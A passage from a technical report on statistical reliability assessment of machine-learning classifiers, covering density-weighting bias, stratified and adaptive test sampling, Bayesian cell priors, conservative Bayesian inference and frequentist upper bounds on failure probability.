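If the dataset follows the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, common types of input appear often among the $n$ images, so an equal-chance draw already picks them often. Multiplying by the estimated density increases their influence a second time.

Let $p(x)$ be the density in the latent space and $\lambda(x)$ the failure probability of the ball around $x$. If the points $X$ come from $p$, the simple average of $\lambda(X)$ tends to $\int\lambda(x)p(x)\,dx$, which is the pmi. The weighted average tends to

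$$\frac{E[\lambda(X)\,p(X)]}{E[p(X)]} = \frac{\int \lambda(x)\,p(x)^2\,dx}{\int p(x)^2\,dx} = \lambda + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda(X),p(X))}{E[p(X)]}.$$

The density appears squared, so the method counts the profile twice. The last term is the resulting bias, which is negative when the classifier fails mostly on rare inputs. The estimate is then too low, no matter how many balls the assessor tests.

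The three-cell classifier from the first section shows the size of the effect. Assume that its cells are equally large, so that density is proportional to cell weight. Of 1,000 data points, about 700, 250 and 50 fall in the three cells. The simple average of their failure probabilities is 0.0067, which is correct. Weighting each point by density replaces the cell weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 with their squares:

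$$\frac{0.49\times0.001+0.0625\times0.004+0.0025\times0.10}{0.49+0.0625+0.0025} = 0.0018 .$$

The weighted estimate is almost four times too low, because the classifier fails most often in the rarest cell.

The MNIST results fit this pattern. Dong and colleagues report that the unweighted average for the normally trained network is higher than its test error of 0.0235. The weighted estimate is 0.000474, so the weights alone reduce the estimate at least about fiftyfold. Under their own assumption about the data, the unweighted average estimates the pmi, and the weighted one does not. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule for test inputs in general, that a uniform sample with equal weights is unbiased if the pool of inputs comes from the distribution of interest.

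Density weights are correct when the balls are spread evenly over the latent space, as grid cells are. Dong and colleagues describe the $n$ balls as representing all the balls that would cover the input space, and an even sample of those would need weights. But images collected in use are not an even sample. Keeping one ball per occupied cell would help only if the data were dense enough for nearly every cell that matters to contain a point.

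If the images come from another density $q(x)$, such as that of a balanced training set, the correct weight is the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. The assessor then needs separate evidence about $p$, because a density fitted to the training images estimates $q$. The weighting does no harm if the profile is flat or if failure is unrelated to density, because the covariance is then zero. Even if the balls are evenly spread, balls of equal size in pixel space must also cover equal volumes of the latent space, which an auto-encoder does not guarantee.

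### Drawing cells in proportion to their weight

A simpler design avoids both problems. The assessor draws each cell with a probability equal to its weight, then takes the unweighted average of the results. If the data follow the profile, picking images at random already draws cells with these probabilities, so no density estimate is needed. Otherwise, the assessor can use the ratio $p/q$ to set the chance of drawing each image.

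Suppose that the assessor makes $k$ such draws and runs $t$ independent tests in each cell drawn. The variance of the average has two parts:

$$V[\hat\lambda] = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{kt}, \qquad \sigma_b^2 = \sum_i w_i(\lambda_i-\lambda)^2, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \sum_i w_i\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i).$$

The between-cell variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the failure probability varies between cells, and the within-cell variance $\sigma_w^2$ measures the randomness of pass-or-fail tests inside them. The two add up to $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, so with one test per cell the formula becomes the ordinary binomial variance for $k$ random demands. Extra tests in the same cell reduce only the within-cell term.

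The three-cell example can be extended to many small cells of three kinds, with the same shares of demands and failure probabilities. The pmi is again 0.0067, with $\sigma_b^2$ = 0.00046 and $\sigma_w^2$ = 0.0062. The table gives the results for 1,000 draws in which the estimate happens to be exact.

| Tests per cell | Share of variance between cells | Standard deviation | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
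| 1 | 7% | 0.0026 | 0.0118 |
| 10 | 43% | 0.0010 | 0.0087 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.0007 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.0007 | 0.0080 |

After about 100 tests per cell, the assessor can tighten the bound only by drawing more cells, each of which may need a human label. If a new cell costs $c_1$ and one more test costs $c_2$, the most efficient number of tests per cell is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{c_1\sigma_w^2}{c_2\sigma_b^2}} .$$

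Here, if a label costs as much as 1,000 automatic tests, the best number is about 116.

The assessor can get a bound without estimating the two parts separately, because the sample variance of the $k$ estimates $\hat\lambda_i$, divided by $k$, already includes both. Randomness in the tests spreads the estimates further apart. The published formula reduces to this expression when all the weights are equal. It can therefore omit a separate term for test noise in this design, provided that the errors are independent from cell to cell and the assessor runs fresh tests each time a cell is drawn again. A wrong label, or perturbations unlike real inputs, still causes an error that may not affect the spread.

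Separate estimates help decide where to run the next test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) deals with a similar problem for large language models, where the $N$ questions correspond to cells and the $K$ repeated answers to each question correspond to tests within a cell. The paper checks its variance estimators on simulated data with known variance components. For paired comparisons of two models, the relative error of the estimated total variance is below 10%.

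### Sampling where failures are likely

Software-testing researchers have developed another way to get more from each label, without norm balls. They start with a large set of unlabelled images from operation, pick a few hundred for people to label, and estimate the network's accuracy on the whole set. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) applied variance reduction to this problem by grouping inputs likely to have similar outcomes.

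An assessor can also deliberately select inputs on which the network is likely to fail and correct for this in the estimate. If image $i$ among $N$ images has probability $\pi_i$ of selection on each draw, and $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator after $n$ draws is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i} .$$

An image with twice the average chance of selection counts half as much, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every failing image has some chance of selection.

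*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) uses this correction in DeepEST, an adaptive method for choosing test images. DeepEST picks the first image at random. It then picks 80% of the images using signs of likely failure, such as low confidence or distance from the training data, and the rest at random. With 200 tests on one MNIST network, the confidence-based version found an average of 65 of the 132 failing images, while simple random sampling found fewer than three. DeepEST's accuracy estimates were about as precise as those of earlier methods.

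The correction can make an estimate unstable when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose a group of confident images has a tenth of the average chance of being selected. In a run of 200 tests, one failure in this group adds 0.05 to the estimated failure rate, compared with 0.005 under simple random sampling. Most runs include no such failure and underestimate the rate, while a few greatly overestimate it.

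Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) found this behaviour in *DeepSample*, which compared eight methods on eleven networks. Their two-stage method, which picks a group of images by expected failure and then a random image from the group, produced large outliers whenever it picked a failing image that the confidence score had marked as safe. Stratified sampling was the most dependable. It divides the images into ten groups, tests more images from large or varied groups, and weights each group's result by its size. By their count, it was among the best three methods for estimating accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, compared with 12 for simple random sampling.

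More recent papers apply the same ideas to language models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses another model's uncertainty to group the questions, then allocates tests to the groups much as stratified sampling does. It reports that this reduces mean squared error by up to 28% and requires, on average, 22.9% fewer expert labels for the same precision.

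Norm balls have a potential advantage over these methods because one label supports many tests. For the same number of labels, norm balls can reduce the variance by a factor of at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/\sigma_b^2$, which is about 14 in the example with three kinds of cell. If the classifier gets nearly every ball either entirely right or entirely wrong, $\sigma_b^2$ is close to $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ and the extra tests barely reduce the variance.

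The operational methods also have a weakness as support for a safety claim, because both studies by Guerriero and colleagues measure how close the estimates come to the true accuracy, not how often an upper bound holds. The image classifiers in the 2024 comparison had accuracies between 57% and 95%, so they failed often. In the 2021 study, the most accurate network was right 99.05% of the time, and simple random sampling with a small sample found no failures in 18 of 30 runs. An upper bound on the failure probability calculated with the normal approximation would have been zero in each of those 18 runs.

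## What do priors on the cells imply for the total?

When a cell passes all its tests, the Liverpool model estimates both its failure probability and its variance as zero. A Bayesian assessor instead gives each cell a prior, so some probability of failure remains after any finite number of passed tests. But a grid of 62,500 cells needs 62,500 priors, which together imply a prior on the pmi that the assessor may never have examined.

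### Beta priors for the cells and a Dirichlet prior for the weights

The usual prior for a cell failure probability is the Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Its density is proportional to $\lambda_i^{a_i-1}(1-\lambda_i)^{b_i-1}$. If $r_i$ of $n_i$ tests fail, the likelihood is proportional to $\lambda_i^{r_i}(1-\lambda_i)^{n_i-r_i}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with parameters $a_i+r_i$ and $b_i+n_i-r_i$. Its mean and variance are

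$$\mu_i = \frac{a_i+r_i}{a_i+b_i+n_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}{a_i+b_i+n_i+1}.$$

The prior therefore acts like a record of imaginary earlier tests, with $a_i$ failures and $b_i$ passes. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), acts like one failure and one pass.

The assessor can use a Dirichlet distribution for the weights, which extends the Beta distribution to several probabilities that sum to one. It has one parameter per cell, which acts like a number of imaginary demands in that cell. Each real demand adds one to the parameter of the cell where it falls. If the updated parameters are $\alpha_i$ and their sum is $A$, the mean weight of cell $i$ is $\omega_i = \alpha_i/A$. The weights of any two different cells $i$ and $j$ then have the negative covariance $-\omega_i\omega_j/(A+1)$, which the Liverpool model leaves out.

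If the cell failure probabilities are independent of each other and of the weights, the posterior mean and variance of the pmi are

$$E[\lambda] = \sum_i \omega_i\mu_i,$$

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_i \left(\omega_i^2 + \frac{\omega_i(1-\omega_i)}{A+1}\right)v_i + \frac{1}{A+1}\sum_i \omega_i\left(\mu_i - E[\lambda]\right)^2 .$$

The last sum comes from uncertainty about the weights, and it is zero if all the cells have the same mean failure probability. If the assessor knows the weights exactly, $V[\lambda]$ reduces to $\sum_i w_i^2 v_i$.

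These formulas avoid the upper bound of zero in the example with ten equally weighted cells and 100 failure-free tests per cell. With a uniform prior, each cell's posterior is Beta(1, 101), which has a mean of 0.0098 and a standard deviation of 0.0097. The pmi has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.0031, so the normal approximation gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.016. However, the ten priors together have the effect of adding ten failures to a record with none, so the mean is nearly ten times the true pmi of 0.001, and the bound is four times the 0.0037 that the binomial calculation gives for 1,000 failure-free random tests.

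### Priors on the partitions of ordinary software

An assessor can use the formulas of Miller and colleagues to adjust an estimated failure probability when the expected use of the software changes. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, list three adjustments from the Miller paper: discarding tests, running more tests and changing the weights.

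Suppose 1,000 random tests of the three-cell classifier fell in the cells in the proportions 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the demands of the new customer from the first section fall in the proportions 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If the assessor discards tests to match the new proportions, only 333 can be kept, because cell 3 has just 50. Matching them by adding tests takes 167 new ones, 125 of them in cell 3. Changing the weights requires no new tests, but the estimate for 15% of the demands then depends on 50 tests and the prior.

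Pietrantuono and his co-authors combine the Beta and Dirichlet distributions to handle an uncertain profile. In their worked example, a web service has five partitions, each with a uniform prior on its failure probability. The service receives 4,000 requests and fails on five.

| Partition | Requests | Failures | Posterior mean failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 800 | 1 | 0.0025 |
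| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 0.0025 |

Before deployment, the assessor expected partition 1 to receive 10% of requests and partition 3 to receive 40%. With that profile the estimated pfd is 0.002648, and swapping the two shares raises it to 0.005229. Using the observed requests to set the Dirichlet parameters gives an estimate of 0.002491, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 from the variance formula above. Uncertainty about the weights contributes less than 1% of the variance.

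The estimate of 0.002491 is about twice the observed failure rate of 5 in 4,000, or 0.00125, because the uniform prior on each of the five partitions has the effect of adding one imaginary failure. Together the priors add five, as many as were observed. A single uniform prior on the pfd would add only one, giving an estimate of 6/4,002, or 0.0015.

Pietrantuono and colleagues also tested the method on five language-processing services, first with equal weights on each service's partitions and then with a profile changed by about 30%. Updating the model with operational data reduced the average error in the estimated pfd from 0.0243 to 0.0051. For profiles that change during operation, they compared models that use different lengths of history and chose the one that best predicted the latest requests. After a change of about 70%, this reduced the average error from 0.084 to 0.019, although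 the estimate for one service was still three times the true value. The services failed on between 3% and 29% of requests, and the study compared mean estimates, so it is weak evidence about upper bounds for reliable systems.

The study treats the failure probabilities of the partitions as independent, which it considers plausible if bad results in one partition would not change the assessor's opinion of another. It calls this assumption a limitation that may significantly affect predictions from few observations.

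### What 62,500 uniform priors imply

Suppose that all the cells of the Siemens grid have the same known weight, 1/62,500, and that the assessor gives each cell an independent uniform prior. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The pmi is the average of 62,500 such quantities, so before any test it has

$$E[\lambda] = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad V[\lambda] = \frac{1}{12\times 62{,}500} = 0.00000133 .$$

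The standard deviation is 0.00115, so an assessor who claims to know nothing about any cell is implicitly claiming, with 95% probability, that the pmi lies between 0.498 and 0.502. The implied prior probability of a pmi below 0.01 is less than $10^{-97{,}000}$.

Now suppose the classifier passes 998 tests in every cell, for a total of 62,375,000 tests. Each cell then has the posterior Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of nearly 0.001. The table compares the result with that of a single uniform prior on the pmi. The comparison treats the tests as random demands, which is exact if all the cells have the same failure probability.

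| Prior | Mean before tests | Standard deviation before tests | Mean after tests | Standard deviation after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each cell | 0.5 | 0.00115 | 0.001 | 0.000004 |
| Uniform on the pmi | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.000000016 | 0.000000016 |

The two posterior means differ by a factor of about 62,000. With equal weights and equal numbers of tests, the mean from the cell priors is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, counting both real and imaginary ones. The cell priors add 62,500 imaginary failures in 125,000 imaginary tests, so the mean is 62,500/62,500,000, or 0.001. More tests in every cell would lower the mean only in proportion to the number of tests per cell. Dividing the grid into smaller cells with the same total number of tests would raise it, even though the classifier and its test record would be the same.

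The standard deviation is so small because averaging 62,500 independent cells again divides each cell's uncertainty, here about 0.001, by 250. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.00099 to 0.00101, and a true pmi of 0.000001 lies far below it.

A mean that is too high errs on the safe side, but the same certainty is dangerous when the cell priors are optimistic. Suppose an assessor chooses Beta(1, 999) for every cell before testing, based on experience with similar classifiers, and the true pmi is 0.002. One test per cell then gives about 125 failures in 62,500 tests, which alone would give an estimate of 0.002. Each prior is worth only 1,000 tests, so none looks extreme, but together they add 62,500 imaginary failures in 62.5 million imaginary tests. The posterior mean is therefore 0.00100 and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.00101, about half the true pmi.

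### When analyses of the parts and the whole disagree

Reliability engineers meet a similar problem in systems of components. Suppose a system that works only if all ten of its components work passes 100 tests. With a uniform prior on the reliability of the whole system, the posterior mean reliability is 101/102, or 0.990. With an independent uniform prior on the reliability of each component, the mean for the system is $(101/102)^{10}$, or 0.906. The second estimate of the failure probability is almost ten times higher, although every system test also tested every component. Engineers call this disagreement the Bayesian anomaly.

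A difference between the two analyses is called aggregation error, and agreement between them is called perfect aggregation. Azaiez and Bier (1996), in *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems*, describe the error as "almost inevitable". An assessor with data on both the parts and the whole therefore has to choose which analysis to use, and the choice can change the answer.

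The cell method does allow perfect aggregation in one special case, where the assessor learns the weights from the same random demands that test the classifier. Every demand then has one of $2m$ possible outcomes, a pass or a failure in one of the $m$ cells. Give these outcomes a Dirichlet prior, with parameter $a_i$ for a failure in cell $i$ and $b_i$ for a pass there. This prior has two useful properties:

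- The cell failure probabilities are independent of each other and of the weights. Each has the prior Beta($a_i$, $b_i$), and the weights have a Dirichlet prior with parameters $a_i+b_i$.
- The probability of a failure in any cell, which is the pmi, has the prior Beta($\sum a_i$, $\sum b_i$).

The separate cell priors and the single prior on the pmi are therefore parts of one joint distribution. They remain consistent as demands arrive because each demand adds one to exactly one parameter. With uniform priors in $m$ cells, the matching prior on the pmi is Beta($m$, $m$), which has a mean of 0.5. Its standard deviation is 0.15 for five cells and 0.0014 for 62,500 cells.

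The web-service example almost meets the condition. Its Dirichlet parameters are the observed request counts, which differ from the required values only by the two imaginary tests per partition. A single analysis with the prior Beta(5, 5) gives a mean of 10/4,010, or 0.002494, compared with the published 0.002491. Dividing the requests into partitions therefore affected the estimate of the total almost only by strengthening the prior. The partitions still help to find the weak partition and to recalculate the pfd when usage changes.

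### Situations instead of small cells

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses a much coarser division for machine-learning components in vehicles. It divides the vehicle's possible operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and gives each situation its own failure probability. It estimates these probabilities with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta or Dirichlet distribution. After $N$ observations, its uncertainty is $2/(N+2)$ with the paper's settings, and the standard opinion about a situation starts from a uniform prior.

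The system may not know which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to dry weather when a failure occurs, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. In a simulation of 5,000 cycles across eight situations, with the true situation always known, the estimates approached the true values but remained less certain for rarer situations.

The main experiment used a YOLOv12 object detector and 10,000 images from BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. Each labelled person counted as one trial, and the detector failed if it missed the person. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, so its estimated probability of detection was 0.653. In clear daytime images, the estimate was 0.650. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people, and the estimate was 0.25.

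An assessor who keeps the situations separate can see this difference and estimate the effect of a new profile. If the share of people who appear in fog at dawn or dusk rose from 0.1% to 10%, the overall probability of a miss would rise from 0.347 to about 0.387, but the new figure would depend heavily on 22 observations.

Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall estimate. It has the same mean as a pooled estimate made without distinguishing the situations, but its uncertainty is about 21 times larger for people and 15 to 25 times larger across the classes in their comparison. They conclude that pooling can hide uncertainty and lead to overconfidence.

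Much of this gap probably comes from the number of situations. Suppose there are $k$ situations and situation $i$ has $N_i$ of the $N$ observations. Its uncertainty is about $2/N_i$ and its share of the observations is $N_i/N$, so the weighted average of the uncertainties is about $2k/N$. The pooled uncertainty is about $2/N$, which is $k$ times smaller regardless of how the detector performs. The weather and time-of-day labels in the experiment would give at least fifteen combinations.

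The Beta and Dirichlet formulas give a different result. If the shares of the situations are estimated from the same 24,650 observations, the standard deviation of the overall detection probability is about 0.003, almost the same as for the pooled estimate. A variance 21 times larger would correspond to only about 1,150 observations and a standard deviation of 0.014. Pooling does not hide that much uncertainty if the mix of situations stays the same and the trials are independent, though it is misleading if the mix changes.

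The prior matters little when a situation has plenty of data. Changing the assumed detection probability from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear days, with 4,242 observations, from 0.6499 to 0.6503. For fog at dawn or dusk, the same change moved the estimate from 0.217 to 0.283. The only truck in fog at night was missed, and the estimated detection probability of 1/3 there came mostly from the prior. A fine grid of cells already leaves many situations with little data and estimates dominated by the prior. Herd and colleagues warn that a realistic description of driving conditions would have the same effect, because it would need dozens of context dimensions.

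### Weaker priors, scaled priors and a prior on the total

An assessor might try to solve the problem by weakening the cell priors. The table shows three versions for 62,500 equally weighted cells, followed by a single prior on the pmi. In every row, the classifier has passed 998 tests in each cell.

| Prior | Imaginary failures in total | Standard deviation of the pmi before tests | Mean pmi after tests |
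|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) on each cell | 62,500 | 0.0012 | 0.001 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) on each cell | 31,250 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Beta(1/62,500, 1/62,500) on each cell | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.000000016 |
| Beta(1, 1) on the pmi | 1 | 0.29 | 0.000000016 |

Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common alternative to the uniform prior, only halves the posterior mean. Dividing the uniform prior's parameters by the number of cells corrects the mean completely, because all the cells together then contribute one imaginary failure. But this prior still implies that the pmi is almost certain to be close to 0.5 before testing.

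The scaled prior also puts nearly all its probability close to 0 and 1. This amounts to the strange assumption that the classifier is either almost always right or almost always wrong in each cell, and that a single test is enough to tell which. Suppose that every cell has a failure probability of 0.001 and the assessor runs one test per cell. About 62 tests fail. The posterior mean is about right, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.000011, while the posterior mean would vary between test campaigns with a standard deviation of 0.00013. The nominal 97.5% upper bound, calculated as the posterior mean plus 1.96 posterior standard deviations, falls below the true pmi in about 40% of campaigns.

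In fact, no choice of independent cell priors can express real doubt about the total when the weights are known and spread over many cells. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, which it reaches only if it is always 0 or 1. For $m$ equally weighted, independent cells with this mean, therefore,

$$V[\lambda] \le \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{m} .$$

If the assessor expects a pmi of 0.001 and puts independent priors on 62,500 cells, the standard deviation of the pmi can be no more than 0.00013. A reasonable assessor could easily be uncertain by a factor of two or three, which independent priors cannot represent. Unequal weights don't help much. On the Siemens grid each weight is at most about four times the average, so the limit on the standard deviation at most doubles.

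In the special case of perfect aggregation, parameters of $1/m$ give a uniform prior on the pmi with independent cells, which seems to escape this limit. This result depends on the weights, whose matching Dirichlet prior has parameters of $2/m$. That prior makes the expected sum of the squared weights about 1/3, as if three cells shared all the demands equally. This contradicts the estimated profile of the Siemens example, where tens of thousands of cells have appreciable weight.

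The assessor can instead put a prior directly on the pmi and update it with the results of random demands from the profile. This preserves the uncertainty about the total but does not use the evidence from cell-by-cell testing. To keep both, the assessor has to make the cell priors dependent, so that failures in some cells raise the estimates for the rest. Hierarchical priors do this by giving the cells shared, uncertain parameters.

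### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior on the pmi still contains details that the assessor has no evidence for. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only a few prior beliefs, and the method computes the worst posterior result over all priors that satisfy them.

Suppose, for example, that the assessor is 90% sure that the pmi is no higher than 0.0001 and has no other prior belief. The claim to support is that the pmi is no higher than 0.001. After $n$ failure-free tests, the worst prior has two parts:

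- It puts the favourable 90% exactly at 0.0001. Values below this would explain the failure-free record better and so strengthen the claim.
- It puts the remaining 10% just above 0.001. The claim is false there, but a higher value would have made a failure-free record less likely and would count for less after the tests.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible posterior probability of the claim:

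$$P(\lambda \le 0.001 \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.9\,(0.9999)^n}{0.9\,(0.9999)^n + 0.1\,(0.999)^n} .$$

Before any tests, this probability is 90%. It reaches 95% after 830 failure-free tests and 99% after 2,663. The frequentist calculation needs 2,995 tests for a 95% bound and 4,603 for a 99% bound. The difference comes entirely from the prior belief. If the assessor were only 50% sure that the pmi is no higher than 0.0001, reaching 95% would take 3,270 tests, more than the frequentist calculation needs.

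The belief in this example concerns the whole classifier. If the assessor instead held it independently for each of 62,500 cells, they would be almost certain that between 56,000 and 56,500 cells have a failure probability of at most 0.0001, which would need much stronger evidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a more general method. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and states the probability that the pfd lies in each. Every prior that agrees with these probabilities defines an inference problem, and the method finds the worst answer among them. They prove that the search can be limited to priors that put each interval's probability at a single point. They also give equations for these points when the assessor wants the probability that the software will handle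 its next $m$ demands without failure, so the assessor can solve for the points instead of searching infinitely many priors.

If the tests found no failures, the solution places each interval's probability at the point in that interval closest to a critical value, $y_*$. This is the upper end for intervals below $y_*$, the lower end for intervals above it, and $y_*$ itself for the interval that contains it. This arrangement is the most damaging because a system with a very high pfd would probably have failed already, and one with a very low pfd poses little future risk.

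Salako and Muhammad compare this approach with a uniform prior on the pfd. The requirement is a 99.01% probability of 46 further demands without failure. For the conservative calculation, they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001.

| Failures seen in testing | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, conservative calculation |
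|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the conservative calculation needs about ten times as many demands as the calculation with a uniform prior. The top interval has 99.99% of the prior probability, and solving the published equations for this row shows that the worst prior puts all of it at a pfd of about 0.00024. A uniform prior spreads the same probability up to 1, so early tests rule out most of it. An assessor who uses a uniform prior because it seems neutral is therefore relying on its exact shape for the reduction in testing.

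The result also depends on the boundaries. Lowering the upper boundary from 0.0001 to 0.00002 reduces the number of failure-free demands required from 46,861 to roughly 39,000, but lowering it further to 0.00001 raises the number to 40,440. If the software has failed one or more times and the upper boundary is above about 0.0002, no number of later correct demands is enough to meet the requirement.

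A failure would be even more damaging in the example with a single 90% belief, because the guaranteed probability of the claim would fall to zero. The worst prior could put the whole 90% at a pmi of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Salako and Muhammad find the same effect for future demands when there are only two intervals. They argue that the zero is not too cautious, because the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to support any claim after a failure. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence for a further belief, such as a probability that the pfd is very low but not zero.

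The worst prior also depends on the claim. The prior that is worst for a bound on the pfd may not be worst for the chance of surviving the next 46 demands, so an assessor cannot reuse one "conservative prior" for every question. Imprecise-probability methods also use a set of priors, but they report the range of posterior results instead of only the worst. Salako and Muhammad suggest combining the two approaches by letting the assessor state each interval's probability as a range. Their calculation assumes that tests are independent, while Salako and Zhao apply conservative inference when the assessor doubts that assumption.

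## What bounds can be had without a prior?

An assessor who distrusts priors can treat the cell failure probabilities as fixed but unknown numbers. Only the test outcomes are then random, so a 95% bound is again a frequentist confidence bound. Because the failure probabilities have no distribution, it no longer matters how closely they are related across cells. The test outcomes must still be independent of each other. The calculations below also assume that the weights and labels are correct and that the tests in each cell are typical of the demands there.

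### Adding up exact bounds for the cells

The standard exact bound for a binomial probability is due to Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. If $r$ of the $n$ tests in a cell fail, the upper bound $u$ with confidence $1-\alpha$ is the value at which $r$ or fewer failures would have had a probability of only $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{n}{k}u^k(1-u)^{n-k} = \alpha .$$

With no failures, only the first term remains, which gives the equation from the first section and a 95% bound of 0.0099 after 300 tests.

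Suppose a classifier has 100 cells with a weight of 0.01 each, and every cell passes 300 tests. The weighted sum of the 95% cell bounds is 0.0099, but a sum of 95% bounds is not in general a 95% bound. For example, a rule that gives a cell's true failure probability 95% of the time and zero otherwise is a valid 95% upper bound for any one cell. With 100 cells, however, at least one bound is wrongly zero in 99.4% of campaigns, and the sum is then too low. Clopper-Pearson bounds usually lie well above the truth, so their sum is too low much less often, but this does not follow from the single-cell guarantees alone.

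The union bound gives a valid way to sum the cell bounds, because the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If the assessor computes each of the 100 cell bounds with 99.95% confidence, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%. All the cell bounds, and therefore their weighted sum, then hold with at least 95% confidence. *Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) gives this proof for bounds that hold simultaneously. The proof does not require the cells to be independent. If they are, the slightly sharper Šidák correction allows 99.949% confidence per cell, which hardly changes the result.

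| Method, for 100 equal cells with 300 failure-free tests each | 95% upper bound on the pmi |
|---|---|
| Sum of 95% cell bounds, uncorrected | 0.0099 |
| Sum of cell bounds with the union correction | 0.025 |
| One bound from all 30,000 tests pooled | 0.0001 |

In this example, the uncorrected sum is safe. If the pmi is above 0.0099, at least one cell has a failure probability above 0.0099, and that cell would pass all 300 of its tests less than 5% of the time. An assessor who claims the bound only when no test fails therefore has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim, even if tests in different cells depend on each other. The union correction also covers assessors who plan to report a bound even if some tests fail.

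### Why the pooled bound is valid

The pooled bound treats the 30,000 tests as if they were random demands, although the assessor fixed the number in each cell. This is legitimate whenever the number of tests in each cell is proportional to its weight. Let $N$ be the total number of tests, so that cell $i$ receives $w_iN$ of them. The probability that none fails is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-\lambda_i)^{w_iN}.$$

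The logarithm is a concave function, which means that its curve bends downwards. A weighted average of logarithms is therefore never more than the logarithm of the weighted average:

$$\ln P = N\sum_i w_i\ln(1-\lambda_i) \;\le\; N\ln\!\Big(\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)\Big) = N\ln(1-\lambda).$$

Therefore, $P \le (1-\lambda)^N$. If the pmi is above the value $u$ for which $(1-u)^N = 0.05$, a failure-free campaign has a probability below 5%, as with random demands.

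The two sides are equal if all the cells have the same failure probability. Otherwise the fixed allocation is more likely to reveal a failure. If one cell fails on 1% of its demands and the other 99 never fail, the pmi is 0.0001. The classifier then has a 4.90% chance of passing 300 tests in every cell, compared with a 4.98% chance of passing 30,000 random demands.

The same example shows why pooling gives a much lower bound. For the pmi to be 0.0099, every cell would need a failure probability of about 0.0099, and each would then have only a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 100 pass is about $10^{-130}$. Adding the cell bounds allows for bad luck in every cell at once, which accounts for a factor of 100 between the pooled and corrected bounds, and the union correction accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

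Pooling also settles the disagreement between priors in the previous section. For a grid of 62,500 equal cells that each passed 998 tests, the pooled 95% bound is 0.000000048. Independent uniform priors on the cells gave a posterior mean of 0.001, about 20,000 times higher than this bound, while a single uniform prior on the pmi gave 0.000000016.

### Cells with too few tests for their weight

If the tests are not proportional to the weights, the weakest cell determines the bound. Since $1-\lambda_i \le e^{-\lambda_i}$, the probability of a failure-free campaign with $n_i$ tests in cell $i$ satisfies

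$$P = \prod_i (1-\lambda_i)^{n_i} \le \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i n_i\lambda_i\Big).$$

Let $\rho$ be the largest ratio $w_i/n_i$ in any cell. Then $w_i \le \rho n_i$ for every cell, so $\lambda = \sum w_i\lambda_i \le \rho\sum n_i\lambda_i$. Hence $P \le e^{-\lambda/\rho}$, which is below $\alpha$ if $\lambda$ is above $\rho\ln(1/\alpha)$. The upper bound is therefore

$$u = \ln(1/\alpha)\,\max_i\frac{w_i}{n_i},$$

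or about 3 times the largest ratio at 95% confidence.

Suppose instead that one of the 100 cells has a weight of 0.3 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.7 equally. With 300 tests in each cell, the largest ratio is 0.3/300, and the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.003. The assessor can restore the old bound by running 8,700 more tests in the heavy cell, or by redistributing the original 30,000 tests so that the heavy cell has 9,000 and each of the others has about 212.

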